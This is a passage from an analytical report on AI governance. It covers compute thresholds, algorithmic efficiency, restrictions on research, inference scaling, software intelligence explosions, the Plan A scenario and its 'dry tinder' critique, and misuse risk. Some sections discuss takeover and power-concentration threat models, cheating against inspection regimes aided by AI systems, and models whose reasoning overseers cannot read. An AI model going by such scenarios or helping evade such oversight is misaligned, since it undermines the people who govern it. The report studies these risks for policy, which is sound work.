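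Governments also have to agree on each reduction. Under the draft treaty, the head of a technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless an executive council approves it. That council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto, so one government could keep an outdated threshold in place. It would be easier to tell when a threshold needs to change. Developers must report every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors can ask for the resulting models, so the authorities would see how capable a model of a given size had become.

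Another approach is to regulate the company instead of the model. If a rule applies to every developer above a certain revenue, Atlas stays covered no matter how little compute it uses to train its next model. Compute and unexpected efficiency gains then matter less, provided the gains happen at a company the rule already covers.

A revenue test protects against efficiency gains only if high revenue is enough by itself to bring a firm under the rules. California's test does not necessarily work this way. If a firm must exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, the revenue test only exempts firms, and a large company whose models fall below the compute threshold escapes. Even when high revenue is enough, the rules miss the developers that premise 2 is about. A company with little revenue, a university group or a secret state project could use Thrift's method without meeting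 a revenue threshold. Rules for companies therefore handle the performance effect well but the access effect badly.

Barnett also suggests concentrating the hardware among fewer owners. Governments could limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres instead. Small developers would still have access to chips, and inspectors could count the chips in those data centres. Dangerous models could still fall below the threshold, but there would be fewer small, untracked clusters for training them.

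### Limits on research

Since better methods cause the problem, the draft treaty tries to slow their development. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips and on training outside monitored facilities. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, stays legal. Monitored training runs may use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method there would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

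Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think there is no alternative. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the clusters that governments must monitor shrink to a third of their size each year, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about entirely new approaches to AI that need far less compute than today's. Barnett agrees in *The Closing Window* that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research.

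The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a precedent by making information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private researchers produced it. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Enforcing a similar restriction on AI research would rely on interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Enforcement is easier because only a few thousand or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work. That advantage would disappear if AI systems learned to do the work themselves, since interviewing people reveals little about research done by machines.

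A less intrusive option would be to limit the compute available for the research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests how well this would have worked in the past. It covers 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each one, Barnett estimated the total operations used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

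He then checked how many of the innovations would have fitted under various caps. About half would have fitted if total operations had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, or if hardware had been capped at eight H100s. Both caps are extremely tight. The draft treaty lets people run clusters twice the size of that hardware cap without monitoring.

The original work on the Transformer, the most important innovation in the set, would have passed easily. It took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on eight older chips, which together had roughly 1% of the speed of eight H100s. A quarter of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a full model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

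The study probably overstates the effect of a cap in one way, because researchers with less compute would plan their experiments more carefully, run them for longer on fewer chips, or look for different ideas. It understates the effect in other ways, because published papers rarely include failed experiments, and a small test may not convince anyone to use a method in an expensive training run. It also leaves out post-training and everything that closed companies keep secret. Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, the compute used to develop the median innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues to 2028, the median will be around 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap at that level might start to slow research.

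### Whether caps weaken more slowly than the trend suggests

Forethought draws a more hopeful conclusion from the evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale. If most past gains were large only because training runs kept growing, then the draft treaty's figure of 3× a year overstates how fast efficiency would improve under a cap. The rate would be closer to the 1.9× in the table, or lower without the one-off switch to the Transformer. A cap on training runs would then stay effective for longer than its designers expect, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

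This is consistent with the study of 36 innovations, which is about finding methods, while Forethought's point is about how much methods help once found. Under a strict cap, researchers could still discover methods with a handful of chips, but some of those methods would be useful only in training runs that the cap forbids.

It is less clear how far the hopeful conclusion applies at 10²⁴ FLOP, a million times the compute behind the 1.9× figure. Methods that are useless at 10¹⁸ FLOP may work well at that scale. Chinchilla's rule, for example, made almost no difference below 10²⁰ FLOP. The MIT results also exclude post-training, and in some cases data improvements help small training runs more than large ones. Developers below the cap might also distill models that others trained above it before the ban, which would give them some of the benefits of scale without a large training run. The treaty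 partly addresses this by limiting further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

Forethought adds that it becomes harder to do the opposite and let training runs grow while slowing research, as *AI 2040: Plan A* would. Larger training runs would make new scale-dependent methods more valuable and easier to notice.

So the 6.3 years in the table may be too pessimistic for a world in which governments limit compute. They are not limiting it now, so larger clusters keep helping to improve efficiency, and any margin a future treaty might have is shrinking at the faster rate.

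### Inference

Thresholds based on training compute ignore the compute used to run a model. This mattered little when most progress came from larger training runs, but it matters more with reasoning models.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), an earlier version of the report on thresholds mentioned above, gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute might therefore perform like one trained with 10²⁷. That would eliminate the thousandfold margin in the earlier example without any improvement in training methods.

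The example is rough. Applied exactly, the rule gives about 6 × 10²⁶, but the evidence behind it suggests each tenfold increase is worth anywhere from threefold to tenfold, so the answer could lie between about 10²⁶ and 10²⁸. The benefit also depends on the task. It is largest for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and for work that takes people a long time. It often levels off after a few tenfold increases, though Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 was still improving with 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model used. In the first version, Ord expected inference scaling to "derail" governance by training thresholds, but the later report says only that it could undermine such governance.

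Adding inference compute to the threshold would make the rule harder to apply. A regulator can say which models a training compute threshold covers because each model's training compute is fixed. Inference compute depends on how each customer uses the model, so the same model could be under the threshold for one customer and over it for another. Ord considers a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This is workable but more complicated, and because so many developers now train their models to reason, it would come close to lowering the threshold for everyone.

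Heavy inference still requires chips, and serving millions of users this way requires a great many. Barnett points out that if dangerous amounts of inference take that much hardware, they may be possible only in data centres that inspectors already monitor. High running costs also make stolen or published weights less useful to someone who wants to deploy a model widely. It is harder to stop someone who wants help with only a few tasks, such as acquiring a biological weapon, because they can afford to spend heavily on each one. Ord therefore expects more models to be capable enough for this kind of misuse.

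Inference is one of several ways to improve a system without improving the model inside it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls these "non-model gains". They also include better surrounding software, such as tools or programs that coordinate several copies of a model, and access to restricted assets such as classified data. In one of the paper's examples, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers found a better way to combine many of its attempts. In another, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a debugger and other tools, and became the first such system to discover a previously unknown security flaw in software.

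These examples show that such gains happen, but not how much of overall progress these gains account for. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models will remain useful, and say that better base models make the complex systems built around them more effective. They want governments to also regulate the companies, the systems built on models, AI agents and the cloud providers that supply the computing power, though they admit that some of this may prove impractical. Cloud providers seem especially relevant because they are well placed to notice when a customer starts using thousands of times more compute, although they can't see what somebody does on privately owned chips.

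A developer with a larger cluster can therefore get around a training threshold too. If Atlas uses its new chips to run existing models for longer on each task, its systems become more capable without any training run crossing the threshold. This weakens the contrast in premise 3, which compares efficiency only with larger training runs and leaves out other uses of the hardware. Part of the contrast remains, because a government that tracks chips still knows where Atlas's are. If Thrift's method spreads, the next developer to use it may have too few chips to be tracked.

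## Efficiency, spare hardware and the speed of later progress

An unexpected advance also changes what forecasters should expect in the following years. If better methods arrive faster than forecast, AI systems that do AI research may be able to speed up their own development without new chips. If developers build larger clusters than forecast, every later method will have more chips to run on. Either could make later progress more abrupt, and researchers disagree about which is worse.

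### When AI systems improve AI software

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of chips stays fixed. Whether this could happen depends largely on how fast research gets harder, which is measured by a returns parameter, *r*. Each doubling of cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2<sup>*r*</sup>, so efficiency doubles if *r* = 1 but rises by only about 40% if *r* = 0.5.

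Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the amount they do each month is proportional to efficiency. The idea is that if a model needs half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. (This treats a saving in training as if it were also a saving in running, which is only roughly true.) To double efficiency, the systems have to multiply cumulative research by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new research as the one before. But they also work twice as fast as they did before. Each doubling therefore takes

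2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

times as long as the last. If *r* is above 1, this number is below 1 and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down, even though machines do all the work.

Ten doublings make a model about a thousand times as efficient. If the first doubling takes a month, the rest follow at very different speeds:

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
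|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 1,500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 months |

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Those are the top and bottom rows of the table, so the range excludes very little. The paper puts the chance that the software loop alone can sustain acceleration at about 50%, before allowing for obstacles such as regulation or conflict.

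The table also makes progress look smoother than it would be. It keeps *r* constant, though returns must fall as software approaches its physical limits, which Davidson and colleagues guess are about 13 orders of magnitude away. It leaves out delays, such as the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. A first doubling in one month would therefore have to come mainly from quicker changes, such as better post-training.

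### What an efficiency surprise says about *r*

Nobody has watched AI systems do all the research, so estimates of *r* come from what human researchers have achieved. When research effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative research grows at the same rate, and

*r* = ln(annual efficiency gain) / ln(annual growth in research effort).

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of the research organisation METR and eight co-authors, uses this relation. They measure research effort by averaging the growth of its inputs, such as staff and the compute used in experiments, weighted by how much developers spend on each. They put growth in both efficiency and effort at 3-fold a year, which gives *r* = 1, the dividing line.

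A higher efficiency figure raises *r*. If efficiency had been improving 6-fold a year with the same growth in effort, *r* would be 1.6, and at 10-fold it would be 2.1. Learning that Atlas has bought a cluster ten times larger doesn't change the estimate, because the purchase is evidence of Atlas's spending, not of the returns to research. This is a good reason to worry more about Thrift's announcement than about Atlas's cluster, even if Thrift keeps its method secret.

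The forecaster who expected a 3-fold gain and saw a 6-fold one could easily revise too far, though, because this is a single noisy year of data. Research effort may also have grown faster than expected, and if it too grew 6-fold that year, *r* is still 1. There are signs of such growth in effort in 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham's team expects that this input is still a small part of total research spending, but nobody outside the laboratories knows.

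Scale-dependent gains lower the estimate further. In a software explosion the chips stay fixed, so past efficiency gains that occurred only because training runs kept growing would not recur. Forethought infers from the MIT experiments that, with fixed compute, efficiency would double every 13 months instead of every 7. If research effort tripled every year, which is a guess, that slowdown would lower *r* from 1.1 to 0.6. This correction is probably too large for a developer that already has an enormous stock of chips, because new scale-dependent methods would still work well on it. Even so, a correction of this kind can move *r* across the threshold.

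### The feedback loop in 2026

AI systems don't do all the research yet, so *r* is only part of the calculation. The important factor at present is how much a better model speeds up the work of making the next one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models the self-improvement loop as the product of three quantities: the return to research, *r*; the rise in research productivity for each point models gain on Epoch's Capabilities Index; and the number of points an efficiency gain adds, estimated at about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. If *r* = 1, each point on the index would have to raise productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. The paper's rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9%, so it concludes that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting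 stronger.

That conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Cunningham's team calculates only the 3× row below. The other rows use the same formula and assume that effort still triples each year.

| Efficiency gain per year | *r* | Productivity gain required per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9×, compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.6 | 26% |
| 3×, the 2024 study | 1 | 15% |
| 6×, Ho and colleagues' main estimate | 1.6 | 9.4% |
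| 10×, Ho's personal estimate | 2.1 | 7.3% |

If efficiency improves 6× a year, the measured 9% is almost enough, and at 10× it is more than enough. It would be rash to infer a self-sustaining acceleration from a number that Ho calls easy to change. But the table shows why someone who learns that efficiency is improving faster than they thought should also take this scenario more seriously.

The 9% is no more reliable, because it comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, the company's own staff reported being roughly four times as productive. Such self-reports are weak evidence because people are bad at judging how long a task would have taken them without help. Anthropic has also said that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines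 of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. Cunningham's team finds a clear upward trend but considers its size hard to interpret. In the laboratories' tests, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they usually fail at complex debugging.

Even a loop that starts out strong enough may weaken. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI systems are good at improving only one. If they cut that part's compute a thousandfold, the total still falls by only about half. Cunningham's team expects "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress is rapid on the tasks that AI does well and then stalls on the rest. Experiments could cause a similar stall. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for work other than final training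 runs. If researchers need more experiments to make use of more ideas, a fixed stock of chips will limit what even a very large number of AI researchers can do. One attempt to measure how far extra labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

AI systems could also get much better at making AI software but little better at anything else. Efficiency gains would then accelerate on the laboratories' own benchmarks, while the abilities that make a catastrophe possible would lag behind.

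### Explosions that need chips

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could improve software and design better chips, and that robots could build more chip factories. They therefore distinguish a software explosion from an "AI-technology" explosion, which also needs better chip designs, and from a "full-stack" explosion, which needs more factories as well.

| Explosion | What has to improve | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates |
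|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About 3 months to train a model | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip designs | Many months to produce the new chips | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Software, chip designs and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% |

The explosions that involve hardware are more likely to accelerate but would take longer to begin. Historical data suggest that each doubling of chip research has produced about five doublings of the operations a dollar buys, a much higher return than software's 1.2, though part of the gain came from inputs other than human thought. An unexpected improvement in hardware price performance can therefore raise estimates of a later explosion, much as an efficiency surprise can. Unexpected growth in spending can't, unless the extra money comes from revenue that AI generates and so will keep growing as models improve.

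The three explosions would also distribute power differently. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power strongly among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If better chips are necessary, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also have some of that power. If new factories are necessary, so would anyone with a strong industrial base, including China and the Gulf states.

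Efficiency gains favour followers while people set the pace of research, but could strongly favour the leader once machines do. The argument that efficiency is dangerous because it spreads capability therefore fits slower progress better than it fits the efficiency-only explosion, which spreads power least. When efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a follower four months behind uses methods about 1.4 times worse than the leader's. In the *r* = 1.5 row of the table above, the leader becomes a thousand times as efficient in 4.4 months, and a follower four months behind has missed almost all of that gain. The follower may learn everything eventually, but by then the leader has had several months with far more capable systems than anyone else. The leader also needs a lot of chips to run the AI researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare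 that automating AI research would be "a power grab" even if the systems obeyed their owners perfectly.

### The overhang argument

The first argument against large clusters is that a better algorithm could let their owners do much more with the hardware they already have. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its example is a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for a factor of 43,000. This is only one problem, and from a different field, but it shows how much better software can speed up work on the same hardware.

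Suppose Atlas has 100,000 chips, Thrift has 10,000, and each copy of the best model needs five chips to run. Atlas can run 20,000 copies and Thrift 2,000. If somebody then publishes a method that lets each copy run on half a chip, Atlas can run 200,000 copies, a gain of 180,000, and Thrift can run 20,000, a gain of 18,000. The same discovery adds ten times as much AI labour at Atlas as at Thrift. Building Atlas's larger cluster did not by itself cause a jump in AI labour, but it made the jump from the later discovery larger.

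On this view, unexpected growth in compute is what we should fear, because each new cluster makes every future improvement in method more consequential. An early efficiency gain could even be reassuring, since people would discover the method while they still had few chips to use it on.

Some people concluded that developers should advance AI as quickly as possible. They argued that if the best systems always need a large fraction of the world's computing power, no single breakthrough could make it possible to run thousands of them at once. Change would then be gradual, and society would have time to adapt. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for moving fast.

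Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that steady growth in computing power guarantees steady effects. They point out that evolution from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, but other animals had no time to adapt to the result. An AI system that uses much of the world's computing power might be clever enough to find algorithms and chip designs that soon let thousands of faster systems run. They think there is much room for such improvements, because a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a human being uses as much as a large light bulb.

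They also point out that training a model usually takes more hardware than running it. Once a developer finishes a training run, the chips it used are free to run copies of the model. In the example above, Atlas has an overhang of 20,000 copies on the day its model is ready, without any new method. Racing can't remove this overhang, because every training run creates one. Even if racing did make progress smoother, they say, releasing ever smarter systems as early as possible would do nothing to make AI systems care about what their designers intend.

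These replies rebut the case for racing fairly convincingly, but they also assume that spare hardware is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares add that Altman's later rush to build far more hardware showed that his argument was an excuse. That may be true, but the natural conclusion for someone who really believes the overhang argument is to build fewer chips.

### Letting compute grow while methods wait

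The AI Futures Project has proposed almost the reverse. Its *AI 2040* announced *AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction, in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. During the delay, they let training compute grow enormously and hold back progress in algorithms. The scenario is the most detailed attempt so far to decide which source of AI progress is safer, so it is a good test of the claim about efficiency.

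*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how the deal would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find existing chips, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. Companies would keep training better models under a ceiling that rises at the same rate for both countries. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use those systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make smarter systems safe. Going too slowly is also risky, because the longer the deal has to last, the more likely it is to fall apart and the more time secret projects have to catch up.

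The preference for compute over algorithms rests largely on premises 2 and 3. AI Futures Project published a list of open research questions the day after its *Plan A* scenario, and in the comments a team member explains that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to secret projects. *Plan A* steers companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as large libraries of training tasks, software designed for particular chips, and methods that work only at scale. There is also a technical reason to prefer compute. Developers with plenty of it can use very large models that reason in text people can read and check, while those with little have more reason to use smaller models whose internal reasoning nobody can read.

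All of this depends on finding the chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of them. Most are in data centres as big as small cities, and the governments could use sales records to find the rest. The team estimates elsewhere that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

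The hidden stock is large in absolute terms. The team's median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, before allowing for the chance of detection. At full speed, that many chips could perform Atlas's training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than a day. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers clusters of more than 16 H100s.

The plan tolerates this because a secret project would still be slow. AI Futures Project estimates that with ten times less research compute, an intelligence explosion would take six times as long, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. A project with 1% of the world's compute would then take 36 times as long. If everyone's chips together could complete the explosion in a year, the secret project would need 36 years, or 12 at the fast end of the interval. This is consistent with the plan's claim that a hidden project would take more than a decade. As legal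 compute grows, the hidden stock becomes a smaller part of the total, so even a successful secret project would face much stronger systems.

### The dry tinder objection

The rule that makes a secret project slow also makes a large legal one fast. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, also first author of *Three Types*, bases its objection on this. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills with buildings made of dry tinder.

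In the scenario, the pause on software begins around 2030. By 2033 the world has about 100 times as much compute, and by 2040 about 100 times as much again. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase makes an explosion five times faster. If the deal collapses in 2033, the explosion is 25 times (5²) faster than in 2030, so one that would have lasted a year would take two weeks. If the deal collapses in 2040, the explosion is about 600 times (5⁴) faster and would take less than a day.

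I wouldn't take the last figure literally. It extends a rough rule across four orders of magnitude, and training and testing a model involve steps that more chips can't shorten indefinitely. With the AI Futures Project's interval of 3.5 to 8, the speed-up by 2033 is between 12-fold and 64-fold. The team says most of its uncertainty here comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now, so the disputes about measuring efficiency affect this estimate too. But even with a 12-fold speed-up, a year of progress would take a month, which would give governments very little time to react.

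Unused algorithms could allow sudden progress, just as spare chips could. Under the plan, companies can research new algorithms but must publish them, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could use all the forbidden methods at once. More countries and companies would also have enough hardware to try. Each would know that a rival might finish within days, which gives everyone a reason to break the deal first.

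The plan would use deterrence to prevent cheating. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side. If one country cheated, the other would withhold the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

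Davidson doubts that it would work. Even a few days' delay in detecting cheating could be too long, and inspectors might face a cheat with millions of expert-level AI systems looking for gaps in the inspections. The victim would then have to destroy the cheat's chips before the cheat could defend them or copy its models elsewhere. Davidson most doubts that a government would go through with the attack. Nuclear deterrence discourages each side from attacking first, but here China would have to attack first if the United States cheated, knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return. By the late 2030s it would also have to destroy factories and robots that make up most of both economies. Davidson suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems instead.

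How much the spare hardware matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without the plan. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one later could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk without the plan were 10%, the plan could create the danger it is meant to prevent.

Davidson instead leans towards building no more chips or factories and improving capabilities slowly through software. He admits that better software tends to leak to secret projects and may produce systems whose reasoning is harder to read. His main argument is that this choice is easier to reverse. Governments that start with few chips can add more later, but once they have built data centres, they will be very reluctant to destroy them. He is still broadly sympathetic to Plan A. The AI Futures Project has said that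 it would like to see a version that limits compute instead of algorithms, and that such a version would be easier to enforce.

So people who take the danger equally seriously, and use nearly the same numbers, disagree about which source of progress to restrain. Efficiency is the more dangerous source if the main worry is secret projects, but larger compute is more dangerous if the main worry is a sudden breakdown among the leaders.

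Outside the scenario there is no deal, and developers generally use a better algorithm as soon as they find it, so unused methods don't accumulate. Larger clusters today still increase what an undiscovered method could do. But Davidson's 25-fold and 600-fold figures describe years in which hardware grows while software doesn't improve, so they can't be applied directly to the risk from a cluster that Atlas builds now.

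### A method that needs very little compute

Other critics of Plan A think its more serious gap concerns efficiency. The plan controls how people use giant clusters but leaves ideas public. If researchers published a fundamentally more efficient way of learning that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, tracking 98.5% of the world's chips would no longer help. Byrnes, who estimated the savings behind nanochat, has argued that once such a paradigm exists, tens of thousands of people and groups will probably be able to build superintelligence from scratch.

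The plan's supporters accept part of this. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists the steady improvement of chips and algorithms among the main reasons not to delay for too long. Once somebody can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, he writes, a deal that doesn't rely on trust becomes impossible, because a few scattered supercomputers could be anywhere. He thinks modest steps could slow this down, but preventing it entirely might take measures that look authoritarian.

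They also think a sudden discovery of this kind is unlikely. Researchers have been looking for better methods for a long time, and large jumps that work with far less than the compute used at the frontier have been rare. One defender of the plan cites an estimate that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. This matches the MIT team's estimate and has the same weaknesses. It also covers only progress within the methods researchers have found, which excludes a new paradigm. High intelligence can run on very little power, as it does in human brains, but that doesn't mean anyone is close to discovering how.

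If all research were published, companies would have less reason to race for breakthroughs, since they couldn't keep them to themselves, and governments would learn of breakthroughs early. But any secret project would learn of them at the same time. Critics of full publication would rather restrict what researchers may tell one another, as the draft treaty does, and accept that this would slow the whole field.

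In this scenario, more chips and more efficient methods each increase the risk from the other. A method that cuts the compute needed for superintelligence a thousandfold would bring it within reach of small groups. It would also let the owners of the largest clusters run a thousand times as many copies as they had planned. The more chips the world has built by then, with or without Plan A, the larger that increase would be. The warning sign would be a large efficiency gain that already appears in small models.

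## Whether many developers are more dangerous than few

The spread of a dangerous capability raises the risk of catastrophe only if many developers are more dangerous than few. This is premise 4 of the argument about risk, and whether it holds depends on how the catastrophe would happen. Somebody could deliberately misuse an AI system, a developer could lose control of one, or a small group could use AI to seize power. Having more developers probably makes misuse more likely, but it could make seizing power harder.

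### Misuse and independent risks

Suppose each developer with a dangerous capability has the same small chance *p* each year of causing a catastrophe, by misusing its system or letting somebody else misuse it. If these chances are independent, the chance that all *n* developers avoid a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* at 0.1% a year, the annual risk is about 0.5% with five developers and about 4.9% with fifty. Five developers would take ten years to reach a cumulative risk of 4.9%.

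The 0.1% is invented. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for such probabilities, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model to derive them from. The formula still shows how much the result depends on assuming independence.

Developers may all fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in a safety technique they all copied. Let *q* be the annual chance that a shared cause leads to catastrophe, and *r* the annual chance that a given developer's own mistakes do. The total annual risk for *n* developers is 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table keeps each developer's combined risk at 0.1% and varies how much of it is shared.

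| Share of each developer's risk that comes from a common cause | Risk with 5 developers | Risk with 50 developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% | 4.9% |
| Half | 0.30% | 2.5% |
| Nine tenths | 0.14% | 0.59% |
| All | 0.10% | 0.10% |

If all the risk comes from a common cause, fifty developers are no more dangerous than five. But the number of developers matters unless almost all the risk is shared. If half of each developer's risk is shared, going from five developers to fifty multiplies the total risk by more than eight. If nine tenths is shared, the total risk is still about four times as high.

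Concentrating AI development in a few companies can also cause many systems to fail for the same reason. When many products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor use this comparison to argue against limiting powerful AI to a few companies. Having fewer developers might therefore make failures less frequent but larger, and only very large failures count as catastrophes in this report.

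A more basic problem is that the formula counts developers, while most of the people who might misuse a model are users. A company that publishes its model's weights counts as one developer but gives the capability to anyone with suitable hardware. Customers of closed models can misuse them too. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that in autumn 2025 built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. For misuse, it makes more sense to let *n* be the number of people able and willing to attack, and *p* the chance that each succeeds.

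### Time to prepare

Governments that can't keep *n* small can still try to reduce *p*. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It urges governments to also work on adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. In the example with fifty developers, cutting *p* from 0.1% to 0.01% would bring the annual risk back down to 0.5%.

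Defenders can prepare in the period before a new capability spreads. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She suggests using it to help infrastructure companies rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, prepare vaccines and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these ideas as a sketch and says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

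Toner supports modest efforts to lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, but thinks trying to prevent spread indefinitely would fail. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a given AI capability would similarly have to become more intrusive over time.

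The source of a surprise affects how much time defenders get. In the earlier example of Atlas and its follower, a larger cluster gave defenders three years instead of two before the capability spread. A shared method still gave them two years, but they had to be ready a year sooner. This supports the view that a shared efficiency gain is the more dangerous kind of surprise. In practice, defenders often have much less time, since open-weight models trail the frontier by months.

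Some efficiency gains could leave no buffer. Toner warns that somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The technique would not require training a new model, and nobody could recall the existing copies. A bigger cluster can also improve an existing model's performance, but only for people with access to the cluster.

How well defenders can use the time depends on the kind of attack, and in cybersecurity they have some natural advantages. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long been able to find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Pilz and colleagues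 add that a developer with more inference compute can run more copies of its model in defence, even if an attacker's model is just as good. In cybersecurity, a large cluster in responsible hands therefore reduces the risk from spread.

The transition could still go badly. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software doesn't help much if the hospital has nobody to fix it.

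Biology may favour attackers more. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable protein model might not be enough to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. If so, defenders could fail even with the better model, and the spread of such models might pose an unacceptable risk however far ahead the leading developers were.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rely on defences outside AI. An attacker still has to obtain materials and specialised equipment, and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. Governments can screen orders and track dangerous materials, which helps against any bioterrorist, with or without AI. They go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, saying that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk because information about bioweapons is already online. That seems too strong, because a model can answer a novice's questions and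 correct mistakes, which a web page can't do. When Toner was writing, OpenAI had already reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. Screening would still stop some attackers, but a single successful attack with an infectious agent could be catastrophic, so the number of people able to try matters a great deal.

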